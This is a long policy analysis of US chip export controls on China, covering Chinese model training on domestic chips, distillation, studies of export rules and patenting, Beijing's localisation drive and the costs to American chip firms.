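The clearest success on Chinese hardware comes from Meituan, a food-delivery company. Meituan says it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips without having to restart from an earlier point. Cunningham checked whether this was plausible. The model activates about 48 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) for each token, or fragment of text, and it trained on 35 trillion tokens. The standard approximation is six operations per active parameter per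 token:

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations

At the efficiency Huawei has reported for its own training runs, 50,000 older Huawei chips would need about 33 days. Meituan's account is therefore plausible, though outsiders cannot verify it. LongCat seems to weaken McGuire's forecast that China may lack the domestic compute to train a frontier model by 2027 or 2028, but it does not yet refute the forecast because it is well below the frontier. As recently as 2025, CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* found only two models trained with Chinese chips among those it counted as developed exclusively in China.

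Cunningham estimates that a training run the size of Kimi K3's would take about 49 days on 50,000 of Huawei's newest chips and about five days on the same number of Nvidia GB300s. He concludes that the controls increasingly affect the cost and speed of Chinese training rather than whether it can happen.

Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026 and came close to leading American systems despite Moonshot's comparatively limited computing resources. But it is poor evidence of what a lab can do without American technology, because Moonshot allegedly extracted capabilities from American models and used export-controlled Nvidia chips to develop it (Yu 2026, *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*).

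Kimi K3's abilities are also uneven. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well below the most recent American models at computer security. According to the technology news site The Decoder, neither Kimi K3 nor GLM-5.2 completed a full attack on any of 41 test tasks, while the leading American models succeeded on 20. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the unevenness, since a model trained on another model's answers may pick up some skills much better than others.

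### Why no study can isolate the effect

The effect of the controls is hard to measure because they apply to all of China, which leaves no similar Chinese labs free of them for comparison. Epoch's capability index doesn't allow a before-and-after comparison either, because its record of China's lag starts in 2023, after the first rules. So a steady seven-month lag could mean that the controls did nothing, or that they stopped China from catching up.

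A lack of money is another explanation for the shortage of chips. The China researcher Kyle Chan told the House Select Committee on China that Chinese labs lack compute because of the controls, because Chinese chips are weaker and scarcer, and because the labs have far less capital than their American rivals. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. They would probably have bought fewer chips than their American rivals even in a free market. But the controls may have caused some of that revenue gap, since a company without enough chips has to turn customers away. Beijing's limits on chip imports reduced supply further.

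Scarcity also changed how Chinese labs work. Chan links scarcity to their heavy use of "mixture of experts" designs, which activate only part of a model for each token, and to DeepSeek's methods for reducing the computation needed to process long documents. Such ideas do not close the gap if American labs adopt them too, as in Amodei's example.

Distillation makes the measured gap between Chinese and American models a poor guide to the effect of chips. A lab that distills trains its model on a stronger model's answers, which gives it some of the benefit of the compute that went into the stronger model. Distillation can therefore hide a serious chip shortage, but it works only when there is a stronger model to copy. If American companies block it, Chinese models could fall behind even if Chinese labs have as many chips as before.

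American safeguards against distillation and limits on overseas compute both tightened in late 2026. The Business Times reports that Z.ai has delayed its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, which it had planned to release in November. One person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to the safeguards and said the new compute limits could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) lists DeepSeek among the other labs with delays.

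Comparing Chinese labs could help to separate the two causes. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It compares the change over time in a group that a policy affects with the change in a similar group that it does not affect. The safeguards against distillation apply to every Chinese lab, but the rule on overseas data centres should hurt labs that rent compute abroad much more than a company such as Meituan, which has trained on Chinese chips at home. If the labs that rent abroad slow down in 2027 and the others do not, chips are the more likely cause. With so few labs, the result would only be suggestive, but it would be better than the evidence available now.

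### What Chinese labs expect in 2027

Moonshot's major releases usually come about six months apart. People familiar with the company told The Business Times that Moonshot expects this gap to grow to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas compute. This is the most specific statement of the controls' effect to come out of a Chinese lab, but it is second-hand, and Moonshot may keep some of its overseas access through licences or smaller data centres.

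Longer intervals between releases would leave a lab further behind on average, even if each new model were as competitive as before. Suppose Moonshot's models are always six months behind on the day they come out. With a release every six months, its best model is 6 to 12 months behind, or 9 on average. With a release every 12 months, it is 6 to 18 months behind, or 12 on average. The national gap would grow by less, because other Chinese labs release models in between.

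Ahmed says the gap could widen to as much as nine months, which would be well within the range since 2023 and only two months above the average. That would not confirm Anthropic's forecast of a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Z.ai has also kept releasing models. In late November it launched GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, according to the company, performs as well as models three or four times its size.

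### Everyday use

Huawei's disadvantage is smaller in running finished models than in training them, because running them depends more on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic speed. Cunningham estimates that an Nvidia GB300 is equivalent to eight to ten Huawei chips for training a frontier model but only three to five for answering users. Huawei's newest chip also uses about as much energy per token as the GB300.

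DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in a leaked conversation that the company had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he considered equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's recent ones. Cunningham calculates that these Huawei chips could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day if they mostly ran the smaller version of V4. He estimates that DeepSeek's paying customers use 3 to 10 trillion a day. On these estimates, the company could serve its paying customers entirely on Chinese chips, but its free chatbot would need more capacity.

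The whole country would need many more such fleets. According to Epoch AI, the chips that Huawei can make with Chinese high-bandwidth memory amount to only 1.4 per cent of Nvidia's output in 2026 and 3.2 per cent in 2028, measured by memory bandwidth. Huawei's chips with slower memory can handle the first stage of answering a request, when the model reads the user's text, leaving the scarcer chips with faster memory for writing the reply.

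Orders from Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and others should raise Huawei's AI chip revenue from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, and Chinese factories can barely keep up with demand, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). A Chinese hospital or online shop can download a good AI model for free, but companies that run such models for millions of users still have to compete for chips.

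## Did the controls speed up Chinese innovation and self-reliance?

The controls almost certainly led Chinese companies to buy more Chinese chips and chipmaking equipment than they otherwise would have. The evidence that they made China more inventive is weaker. In the best study, Chinese manufacturers did more research and filed more patents after a 2007 US export rule, but that rule covered simpler products than AI chips. Some studies of companies on the Entity List find that innovation rose, while others find that it fell. China's drive for self-reliance also began years before the October 2022 controls.

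A country can become more self-reliant without becoming more innovative, and vice versa. Replacing a hospital's Nvidia server with a slower Huawei one makes China more self-reliant but isn't an innovation. An engineer who finds a better way to train models on smuggled Nvidia chips is innovating while still depending on American technology.

### What manufacturers did after the 2007 rule

In July 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security published a draft rule meant to keep American goods out of China's weapons programmes. It covered 77 categories of products with both civilian and military uses. After companies objected, officials reviewed each product's military value, how much of it American firms exported and whether China could buy it elsewhere, then cut the list to 59 categories. The final rule, issued in June 2007, required a licence whenever an exporter knew, or should have known, that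 a listed product was intended for military use in China. Many exporters could not tell which customers had military ties, so they avoided any sale that looked risky.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, used the 18 dropped categories to measure the rule's effects. They compared Chinese manufacturers that had imported any of the 59 controlled products before 2007 with those that had imported only the dropped ones. The controlled products included jet engines, computer-controlled lathes, ball bearings and lasers. The dropped ones included gear-cutting machines, textile machinery and multimeters. Officials had originally wanted to control both sets of products, so the two groups of importers should resemble each other more than they resemble Chinese industry as a whole.

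The study uses a difference-in-differences comparison covering 2000 to 2013. It accounts for permanent differences between companies and for anything that affected a whole county in a given year.

| Outcome | Share of companies before 2007 | Change in that share, percentage points | Change in amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imports of controlled goods from the US | 27% | −18.2 | −89.5% |
| Imports of controlled goods from anywhere | 53% | −10.1 | −55.4% |
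| Research and development spending | 32% | +3.6 | +49.1% |
| All patent applications | 12% | +2.8 | +41.3% |
| Patent applications related to controlled goods | 2% | +1.1 | +65.1% |
| Active inventors | 14% | +2.3 | +30.4% |
| Chinese suppliers' related patent applications | 2% | +4.4 | +361% |

Suppliers in other countries did not make up for the lost American goods. Chinese importers responded by inventing more, and the increase lasted through the end of the data. They also filed about 42 per cent more patents in technologies unrelated to the controlled goods, so they did more than copy the parts they could no longer buy. The measurable response came from private companies, but the sample had too few state-owned importers to tell whether they responded too.

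The last row of the table covers Chinese companies that made the controlled products and sold them to the affected importers. Almost all of their extra patents were in the restricted technologies. The percentage increase is large, at 361 per cent, because these suppliers started from almost nothing. It amounts to about 0.07 extra applications per supplier per year, or one a year for every 14 suppliers.

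The importers' sales fell by 3.4 per cent and their capital by 5.7 per cent compared with the other group, though the fall in sales is only weakly significant.

### How solid the 2007 result is

Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis in several ways. When they paired each affected importer with a very similar unaffected one, patenting still rose, but the increase in research spending was no longer distinguishable from zero. When they used a weighted comparison group that matched earlier trends, research spending still rose, but the increase in total patents was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Patents related to the controlled products rose with both methods. Patents that the Chinese patent office later granted also rose, so simple copying of foreign inventions is unlikely to explain the increase.

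The result for suppliers is less certain because the tax records that show who sold to whom begin in 2014. The researchers had to assume that a company supplying an importer in 2014 had also done so before 2007. Some of those companies may have won the business later because they had invented a substitute, in which case the study picked them partly for their success.

The evidence is also less precise than the sample of more than 10,000 importers suggests. The rule sorted 77 products into two groups, and importers of the same product are affected by the same changes in its market. When the researchers accounted for this in the import analysis, only half of the estimates were statistically significant even at the loosest conventional threshold, which they attribute to the small number of products.

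Chinese industrial policy could also explain part of the difference. If Beijing gave more help after 2007 to makers of jet engines and machine tools than to makers of textile machinery, companies that used the controlled products might have become more inventive even without the US rule. The study adjusts for tariffs, trade and state ownership, which would account for some of this help but not for research grants to particular industries.

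### From lathes to AI chips

The incentive to replace American goods is much stronger now than in 2007. The 2007 rule applied to military uses and left foreign manufacturers free to sell, while the chip controls apply to the whole country and also cover factories in Taiwan. A Chinese company that builds a good AI chip can sell it to Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. In the study of the 2007 rule, companies that had already patented before it took effect increased their patenting most. Huawei had far more research experience in 2022 than most of those companies had in 2007.

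But AI chips are much harder to replace because they improve so quickly. Suppose a Chinese company needs five years to copy a foreign product. If the product is a lathe that improves by 2 per cent a year, the newest lathe will be only about 10 per cent better than the copy by then. Nvidia's data-centre chips have doubled in speed every 1.43 years, so after five years the newest chip would be about 11 times as fast as the copy.

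The chip rules also withhold the machines a company would need to make its own versions of the restricted chips. A manufacturer that lost access to an American lathe in 2007 could still study a German or Japanese one, but SMIC cannot do the same with extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. The 2007 study therefore gives good reason to expect Chinese companies to try harder, but much less reason to expect them to succeed in making the most advanced chips.

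Patents are a poor measure of success. A company can patent a workaround for a missing part even if the workaround costs more and performs worse. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the extra patents led to lasting gains in productivity. Blanding and Wen (2026) warn in *How US Trade Sanctions Fueled China's Innovation Surge* that controls can spur the breakthroughs they are meant to stop. But the average importer's extra patents are weak evidence of breakthroughs, particularly as its sales fell. Xiong and Chen, who studied Chinese high-tech firms under the more recent controls, argue that patenting surged while economic returns and technical independence stayed limited.

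### More patents and lower profits

Han, Jiang and Mei (2024), in *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling*, measured how far the two countries' technologies have separated by looking at which earlier patents each country's patents cite. Let a be how readily Chinese patents cite American ones, compared with how readily they cite other Chinese ones. Let b be the same ratio for American patents citing Chinese ones. If inventors ignored national borders, both ratios would be 1. The study's formulas simplify to:

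Decoupling = 1 − (a + b) ÷ 2

China's dependence on the United States = a − b

With hypothetical values of a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, decoupling is 0.6 and dependence is 0.4. If American patents then cite Chinese ones more and b rises to 0.4, decoupling falls to 0.5 and dependence to 0.2. In this example, China becomes less dependent on American technology even though the two countries' technologies become less decoupled.

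The two countries' technologies became steadily more integrated after 2000. China's dependence on American technology rose until about 2009 and then fell during the 2010s, while China still had access to that technology and before any of the chip controls.

Han and colleagues also followed listed Chinese companies as their fields became more or less decoupled. They estimate that a year after an increase in decoupling as large as the total change between 2000 and 2019, Chinese companies would file 12.4 per cent more patents, but their return on invested capital would be 0.6 percentage points lower, or about 7.6 per cent of the average return. Productivity would be 2.3 per cent lower after two to three years. The number of citations their patents received, a rough measure of quality, did not change significantly, and the researchers conclude that the companies were reinventing technology that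 already existed. They found no significant effect on American companies.

Decoupling may not bring lasting independence. In an earlier draft, Han and colleagues found that when China depended less on American technology in a field, the field became more decoupled the next year, but more decoupling was followed two years later by greater dependence. They suggest that companies which lose touch with foreign work fall behind when new technology arrives, and then have to import it. If the chip controls follow this pattern, China could catch up on one generation of chips but fall behind on the next. However, the pattern comes from years when Chinese companies that had fallen behind could still buy most new foreign technology, which the controls may now prevent.

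### What happened to companies on the Entity List

The World Bank economists Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024) found in *Technological Decoupling?* that American restrictions reduced patenting by the Chinese companies they targeted. They identified 182 sanctioned companies among about 28,000 Chinese companies that patent regularly. They then compared companies added to the Entity List between 2013 and 2019 with others that had similar patent records. The sanctioned companies filed 9.9 per cent fewer patents than they otherwise would have, and 14.0 per cent fewer after adjusting for quality.

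The decline in patenting came from broken partnerships with Americans. After a company was added to the list, fewer American inventors worked on its patents, and the whole decline occurred at companies that had worked with Americans before. Companies without American partners filed at least as many patents as before. The decline was also smaller at companies in the top tenth of their industry by stock of patents. Huawei, which has a large stock, should therefore lose less than a young company whose best researchers work with Americans.

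These findings are compatible with the 2007 study because the two policies work differently. The 2007 rule restricted access to certain products but left manufacturers free to do other business with Americans. The Entity List names specific companies, which deters partners as well as suppliers. The chip controls restrict both American goods and help from Americans, so they could increase or reduce a company's innovation, depending on whether it had relied on American goods or on American colleagues.

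In both Entity List studies, restrictions helped companies upstream of the sanctioned ones. Han and colleagues report that sanctioned companies and those that built on their technology became less profitable and less innovative, while companies in the fields that the sanctioned sectors drew on became more productive and did more original research. Cao and colleagues found a modest increase in patenting in those upstream fields and a decline downstream. Together with the results for suppliers in the 2007 study, this suggests that the clearest gains from the chip controls should appear among China's makers of chipmaking equipment and materials.

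### Open models and research on efficiency

Chinese developers may also have responded to the controls by relying more on open software. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) counted forks on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A fork is a copy of a project that a programmer makes to use or change it. They looked at the weeks around four American policy events: the August 2022 CHIPS Act, which subsidised American chipmaking, and the export rules of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024.

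Weekly forks (copies) of language-model projects rose by 143 per 1,000 projects among developers whom the researchers classed as Chinese, and by 12 among those classed as American. The difference was largest around the rules that directly restricted advanced chips.

This is an association, as Jin and colleagues say. They did not know where the developers were, so they inferred it from the time of day, counting forks made before 6 p.m. as Chinese and later ones as American. If those times are in Coordinated Universal Time, as GitHub's own records are, the "Chinese" group includes forks made during Europe's working day and the American morning.

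The timing of the events is another problem. The researchers measured changes from the week before each event, and for the October 2022 rule that week overlapped with China's National Day holiday, when fewer people there would have been writing code. In the weeks after the December 2024 rule, DeepSeek released V3, which gave programmers everywhere a reason to copy Chinese projects. The researchers compared language-model projects with other software, which should remove most of the holiday effect but not the effect of news about AI.

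They also found that after the 2022 rules, Chinese researchers published more papers relative to Americans on efficiency topics such as compressing models, using less memory and running models on phones. This fits Kyle Chan's account of how scarcity changed the work of Chinese labs. But the comparison uses the number of papers on each topic, not their share of all AI papers. China's total output of AI research was growing quickly, so its lead would probably have widened in many topics unrelated to saving compute.

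China was also promoting open software before the chip controls. The government's 2015 "Internet Plus" strategy encouraged open and collaborative innovation, and the five-year plan that began in 2021 made open-source communities part of national digital policy. Companies also have commercial reasons to release their models, since a lab that lacks the best model can still win users by giving a good one away. A chip shortage strengthens that reason, because customers who download a model run it on their own hardware instead of the lab's.

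Huawei's phone software is a clearer case of a restriction leading to a substitute, because the restriction took one product away from one company. After the Entity List cut Huawei off from Google's services in 2019, the company developed its own operating system. No particular chip rule can be linked to a particular open model in the same way.

### Beijing's plans and orders to buy Chinese

China has spent an estimated $150 billion of public money on its chip industry since 2014, according to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. The government planned for Chinese companies to supply 70 per cent of the country's chips by the end of 2025, but they supplied about 30 per cent. For years it urged companies to buy Chinese chips, and they resisted because foreign ones were usually better.

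CSIS argues that the controls overcame this resistance by creating demand for Chinese suppliers, which Beijing's subsidies had failed to do. A phone maker that might lose its foreign supplier overnight has its own reason to try a Chinese one, whatever the government wants.

Sales of chipmaking equipment support the argument. Before the controls, Chinese companies supplied 10 to 15 per cent of the equipment China bought. They supplied 25 per cent in 2024 and 35 per cent in 2025, above the official target of 30 per cent. In etching and thin-film deposition, they supplied about 40 per cent. Based on the Entity List studies, one would expect toolmakers to gain, because they supply the companies that the controls hit hardest.

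The critics predicted that Chinese suppliers would gain market share faster after 2022 than before, and faster in restricted products than in others. Chinese equipment makers have gained share faster since 2022, but the figures don't show faster gains in restricted products. CSIS thinks the gains probably came mainly from equipment for older types of chip, most of which foreign companies could still legally sell to China. The Chinese company Naura, for example, reportedly supplies 60 per cent of certain furnaces on SMIC's 28-nanometre lines, which use a process several generations behind the most advanced. Chipmakers may have bought these tools because they feared future restrictions, because the tools had become good enough or because officials told them to.

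In 2024 China's industry ministry reportedly told telecoms operators to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027. The government has also reportedly directed companies to buy Chinese chips and equipment that are less advanced than the foreign alternatives. Sales made under such orders show that Beijing has become more determined to replace foreign technology, but they are weak evidence of how good the Chinese products are.

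Chinese chipmakers' market share can also rise without them making more or better chips. Suppose Chinese companies buy 100 foreign AI chips and 30 Chinese ones, which gives the Chinese makers 23 per cent of the market. If foreign sales then fall to 30, the Chinese share rises to 50 per cent. The research firm TrendForce projects that Chinese makers will have 50 per cent of the country's AI chip market in 2026. That partly reflects real growth, since Huawei is making many more chips than in 2025, and partly the absence of Nvidia.

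China also appears to be making progress on harder problems. Former ASML engineers in a secure laboratory in Shenzhen have reportedly built a prototype extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine, using parts from older ASML machines. If it leads to machines that factories can use, it would be the strongest evidence yet that the controls are producing frontier innovation. But the prototype's dependence on second-hand Dutch parts also shows how much China still needs from abroad.

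### The H200s in Hong Kong

When Washington reopened part of the market in 2026, Beijing kept most of the chips out. In early November, about 600,000 H200s were being held in Hong Kong pending permission to enter mainland China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* adds that most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the power to run them.

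This choice meant giving up a lot of computing power. An H200 is as fast as an H100 at 8-bit arithmetic, so the stockpile had about two-thirds as much computing power as all the AI chips that Huawei is expected to make in 2026. Officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek in July that they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train models but should favour Chinese processors for running them. Total approvals could come to fewer than 200,000 chips. The policy steers demand for running models, which Chinese chips do best, to Chinese chipmakers, and lets the labs use some American chips for training, which Chinese chips do worst.

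China's biggest technology companies still want Nvidia's products and would be much less self-reliant if they were free to choose. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. AsiaOne reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that complies with the export rules. At list price, those orders were worth more than $35 billion, nearly three times the revenue that Huawei expects from AI chips this year.

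Beijing's restrictions on Nvidia's chips suggest that Washington is not alone in pushing China away from American chips, but the US controls may still have contributed. Beijing had wanted self-sufficiency since at least 2014, yet Chinese companies freely bought Nvidia's best chips before 2022. The controls are the obvious explanation for why Beijing later saw more risk in buying them, and CSIS quotes one assessment that escaping the American "chokehold" now matters more than any temporary advance. Huawei's progress may also explain the change, because Beijing could hardly have restricted Nvidia's chips without a domestic alternative.

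The episode also suggests that the effect of the controls is hard to reverse. Beijing stopped Chinese demand from returning to Nvidia after the H200 became legal, so the lack of American chips was not the only reason to buy Huawei's. Washington's reversals over the H20 had given Beijing good reason to intervene.

### How much the controls caused

China's scientific independence has grown for 25 years. Chen and Esposito (2026), in *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation*, searched earlier papers for the scientific phrases in 6.4 million Chinese patents. Between 2000 and 2025, the share of matches to papers from China rose from 1 per cent to 26 per cent, while the share to papers from the United States fell from 32 per cent to 17 per cent. China overtook the United States on this measure in 2021, the year before the chip controls.

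China was also producing more of the new ideas. Among phrases that had entered the scientific literature within the previous ten years, the share that first appeared in a Chinese paper rose from 7 per cent to 46 per cent. By 2025 Chinese patents in semiconductors and AI drew more on Chinese papers than on American ones, though those in high-performance computing and quantum technology still drew slightly more on American papers.

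Part of the increase reflects how many more papers China now publishes. The measure also covers ideas, while the chip controls mainly restrict hardware, so a Chinese engineer can read an American paper about lithography and still have no lithography machine. But because the rise was long and steady, researchers whose data start in 2022 could easily credit the controls with something that was already happening.

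China's state plans for self-reliance also predate the controls. China named seven "strategic emerging industries" in 2012, two years before it set up its chip fund, and made technological self-reliance a priority in its 2016 plan for science. Beijing would have kept pursuing self-reliance without the controls, but the earlier results were disappointing. Han and colleagues found that companies in the industries chosen in 2012 became more integrated with American technology and gained in market value, but their innovation and productivity did not improve. The chip plan missed its main target by 40 percentage points.

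The subsidies and the controls probably reinforced each other. Beijing had subsidized suppliers that few customers wanted to use, and the controls gave customers a reason to use them. If the controls had come in 2005, SMIC would have found few Chinese toolmakers to buy from. Without the controls, SMIC would probably have bought more American and Japanese equipment, and Naura would have had fewer chances to improve its own.

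If Chinese subsidies and US export controls reinforce each other, nobody can divide their combined effect neatly between them. Suppose Chinese toolmakers would have 10 per cent of their home market with neither subsidies nor controls, 15 per cent with subsidies alone, 12 per cent with controls alone and 35 per cent with both. All of these figures except the 35 per cent are invented. Removing the controls would lower the toolmakers' share by 20 points, and removing the subsidies would lower it by 23. Those add up to 43 points, but the total gain was only 25. A critic who blames the controls for 20 of the 25 points and a supporter who credits Chinese policy with 23 of them could therefore both be right.

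Judging by the timing, the controls probably contributed a good deal to China's progress in chipmaking equipment and to purchases of Chinese AI chips. The trends in Chinese science and open models began too early, or the evidence is too weak, to say that the controls contributed much to them. The effect on the most advanced chips is the hardest to judge, because the controls give China its strongest reason to innovate there but also deny it the best tools. If SMIC had been able to buy ASML's best machines, it would have more experience with advanced chips today, but China would have had less reason to build such a machine of its own.

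## What the controls cost US firms and their research

American suppliers have lost sales, profits and jobs because of the export controls, and the largest US makers of chipmaking equipment now ship most of their Chinese orders from other countries. The controls seem to have done less harm to research. Chip companies spent more on it after the controls than before, but the AI boom began at almost the same time, and nobody has separated its effect from that of the controls. By 2026 Nvidia expected record revenue even with China left out of its forecasts.

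### What happened to suppliers of blacklisted companies

The most careful estimate of the costs comes from *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study by Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024, revised February 2025). They recorded when the Commerce Department added Chinese organisations to the Entity List or to two related lists, one of military buyers and the other of buyers whose use of American goods officials could not verify. They then used a commercial database of business relationships to identify which American companies had been supplying these organisations.

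The researchers compared each affected supplier with American firms of similar size in the same industry that sold to China, but not to a listed company. They followed both groups from three years before a listing to three years after. The tariffs of 2018 and 2019 hit whole industries, so they should not explain a difference between the two groups.

| Outcome for affected suppliers | Change compared with similar firms |
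|---|---|
| Revenue | −8.6% |
| Employees | −6.6% |
| Cash flow | Down by 20% of its average |
| Operating profit | Down by 25% of its average (weakly significant) |
| Bank term loans | About −47% |
| Number of customers | About −13% |
| Capital spending | No significant change |

The suppliers stopped selling to the listed companies, as the rules intended, but they also ended relationships with other Chinese customers 50 to 75 per cent more often and formed about 40 per cent fewer new ones. (The study's text gives the second figure as 60 to 68 per cent, but its coefficients imply 38 to 41 per cent.) Crosignani and colleagues suggest that suppliers feared further listings, or feared that an unlisted customer would pass goods to a listed one.

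Three years later, the suppliers had not found replacement customers at home or in allied countries. They seem to have cut staff but kept investing, which suggests managers still expected good long-term business. The study does not measure research spending, and its job figures do not show how many of the lost jobs were in engineering.

The choice of which suppliers to include may exaggerate the estimated losses of revenue and jobs. Some Chinese groups had subsidiaries listed on several dates, and the researchers kept a supplier in this part of the analysis only if the first listing was also the one that hurt its share price most. They say the results are similar, though noisier, when the 17 of 156 cases removed by this rule are included.

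### What the $130 billion measures

The study's best-known figure comes from the stock market. In the 20 days after a listing, the suppliers' shares had an average abnormal return of −2.5 per cent:

Abnormal return = actual return − return predicted from the share's usual behaviour

Suppose a share normally rises 1.2 per cent when the market rises 1 per cent. If the market rises 2 per cent after a listing, the share's predicted return is 2.4 per cent. If the share instead falls 0.1 per cent, its abnormal return is −2.5 per cent. Crosignani and colleagues also allowed for differences in returns between small and large companies and between cheap and expensive shares.

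Share price reactions varied widely. After a quarter of the 250 listings in the sample, the supplier's shares did at least 2.4 per cent better than predicted. But the average supplier's market value fell by $857 million, which comes to roughly $130 billion across 156 suppliers.

The $130 billion is a one-off loss of market value, and the United States did not become poorer by that amount. A company's market value is what investors would pay today for all its future profits, so the figure covers many years. If investors discount future profits at 8 per cent a year, a permanent loss of $10.4 billion a year would reduce market value by $130 billion. The total also combines losses from listings between 2010 and 2022.

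Foreigners own some of the shares, and part of what one company loses may go to another American company or to American customers through lower prices. But share prices leave out the wages lost by people who lose their jobs, as well as any gain in national security, which is the purpose of the policy.

The figure is also not an estimate of what the chip controls cost. The listings cover telecoms, transport and electronics companies, and Washington made them for many reasons, including Huawei's alleged breaches of sanctions on Iran. The October 2022 rules, by contrast, restrict products for the whole of China, and the share-price data end that year. *Collateral Damage*, a CSIS memo on the costs to American industry, wrongly attributes the 2.5 per cent and the $130 billion to those rules alone.

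CSIS also reports that an index of the 30 largest US-listed chip companies fell 8 per cent after the October 2022 rules and 3 per cent after the 2023 update, then recovered. These are raw price changes, so they include the effect of any other news at the time. Even after the recovery, the shares may have been worth less than they would have been without the controls.

### What full decoupling could do to research budgets

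A chip company that loses Chinese customers has fewer sales over which to spread its development costs. CSIS describes a worst case, a "death spiral", in which lower sales lead to less research, which weakens the company's products and reduces sales further.

ITIF's *Decoupling Risks*, published in November 2025, estimates what would happen if American chip companies lost the entire Chinese market. This is hypothetical and goes far beyond the present rules, which leave most types of chip alone. The calculation has two steps:

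Lost sales = China's chip purchases × US share = $151.3 billion × 50.7% = $76.7 billion

Lost research = lost sales × share of revenue spent on research = $76.7 billion × 17.7% = $13.6 billion

In the model, US chip companies would lose 24 per cent of their revenue. The model assumes that research spending falls in proportion to sales, so they would also cut 24 per cent of their research spending, which was $56.2 billion in 2024.

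| Share of China sales lost | Lost sales in first year | Lost research | Lost chip-industry jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (full decoupling) | $76.7 billion | $13.6 billion | Over 80,000 |
| 50% | $38.4 billion | $6.8 billion | Over 40,000 |
| 25% | $19.2 billion | $3.4 billion | About 20,000 |
| 10% (ITIF's Entity List case) | $7.7 billion | $1.4 billion | Over 8,000 |

ITIF chose the percentages in the first column and derived the rest of the table from them. It also assumes that US companies cannot replace any of the lost sales by selling the chips to other buyers. If they could sell half of those chips elsewhere at the same price, every loss in the table would halve.

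ITIF considers it cautious to assume that research stays a constant share of sales, because companies usually cut research by a larger percentage than their sales fall. But a profitable company can also protect its research by paying its shareholders less. The model starts from sales in 2024, when the controls were already in force, so it estimates the cost of further controls, not of the existing ones.

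The model projects that, without decoupling, US companies' sales to China would grow by less than 2 per cent a year, from $76.7 billion to $91.1 billion after ten years, while their worldwide revenue would rise from $318 billion to about $520 billion. The loss from full decoupling would therefore shrink from 24 to about 18 per cent of revenue.

Some of ITIF's funders have a direct interest in the export controls. ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists Nvidia, Intel, Qualcomm, Texas Instruments, Samsung, TSMC, Infineon and the Semiconductor Industry Association among donors of more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year. Much of the model's data comes from the association. Anthropic, which wants tighter controls, is also a donor.

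### What chip companies actually spent

Andreas Schumacher's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, published by CSIS, found no substantial evidence of the predicted damage at 30 leading chip companies. Schumacher used what managers had told investors to identify the companies affected by each set of restrictions, then compared their research spending and patent filings in the two years before and after.

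| Restriction | Research spending, affected companies | Research spending, others | Patent filings, affected companies | Patent filings, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei listing, May 2019 | About +30% | About +30% | +21% | +12% |
| Chip controls, October 2022 | +68% | +27% | Too early to measure | Too early to measure |

The evidence does not show that the 2022 controls increased research. They covered the chips and tools needed for AI data centres, and ChatGPT was released a month later, so the companies that lost Chinese customers also had the fastest-growing sales elsewhere. Schumacher lists this first among several possible explanations, along with new government subsidies and the companies' large profits, which could have protected research from a fall in revenue.

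The comparison cannot show what the affected companies would have spent without the controls. If they would have increased research spending by 75 per cent instead of 68, the controls reduced their research spending by 4 per cent, yet these companies would still look far better than the others. The 30 companies were also the members of a stock index in September 2024, so any company that had done badly enough to drop out would be missing.

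The Huawei comparison is more informative because most of it predates the AI boom. Affected and unaffected companies increased their research by about the same amount, even though Huawei had been a very large customer. This fits the New York Fed's finding that suppliers kept up their capital spending, and Han, Jiang and Mei's study of technology decoupling, which found no significant effect on American companies. With so few companies in each group, the comparison could have missed a modest loss, but contrary to the assumption in ITIF's model, research did not fall in proportion to Chinese sales.

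### Whether lost profits are the right measure

Macchiavelli, who co-wrote the New York Fed study, argues in the CSIS debate *Back & Forth 5* that the controls hurt the companies whose technology Washington wants to protect. Macchiavelli also agrees with other critics that the controls reduce American leverage.

Navin Girishankar and Matt Borman of CSIS accept that American companies lose sales and profits, but they think the better measure is how those companies stand against their competitors. They worry less about a missed sale to Huawei than about Chinese companies reaching the frontier with foreign help, developing substitutes and then pushing American products out of other markets, including the United States. They therefore want allies to impose the same restrictions, so that no foreign competitor can take the sales American companies give up.

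By that standard, the earlier listings worked badly. Crosignani and colleagues found that suppliers in allied countries increased their revenue after their Chinese customers were listed, so American companies lost market share as well as sales. The later chip controls worked better once the Netherlands and Japan joined them, though Chinese suppliers still gained.

The New York Fed study suggests that the government may need to compensate American industry by increasing demand at home for the products it restricts. Macchiavelli fears that such help would waste public money on inefficient "national champions" and names Intel as an example. After 2022, American technology companies bought so many AI chips that Nvidia, at least, needed no such help.

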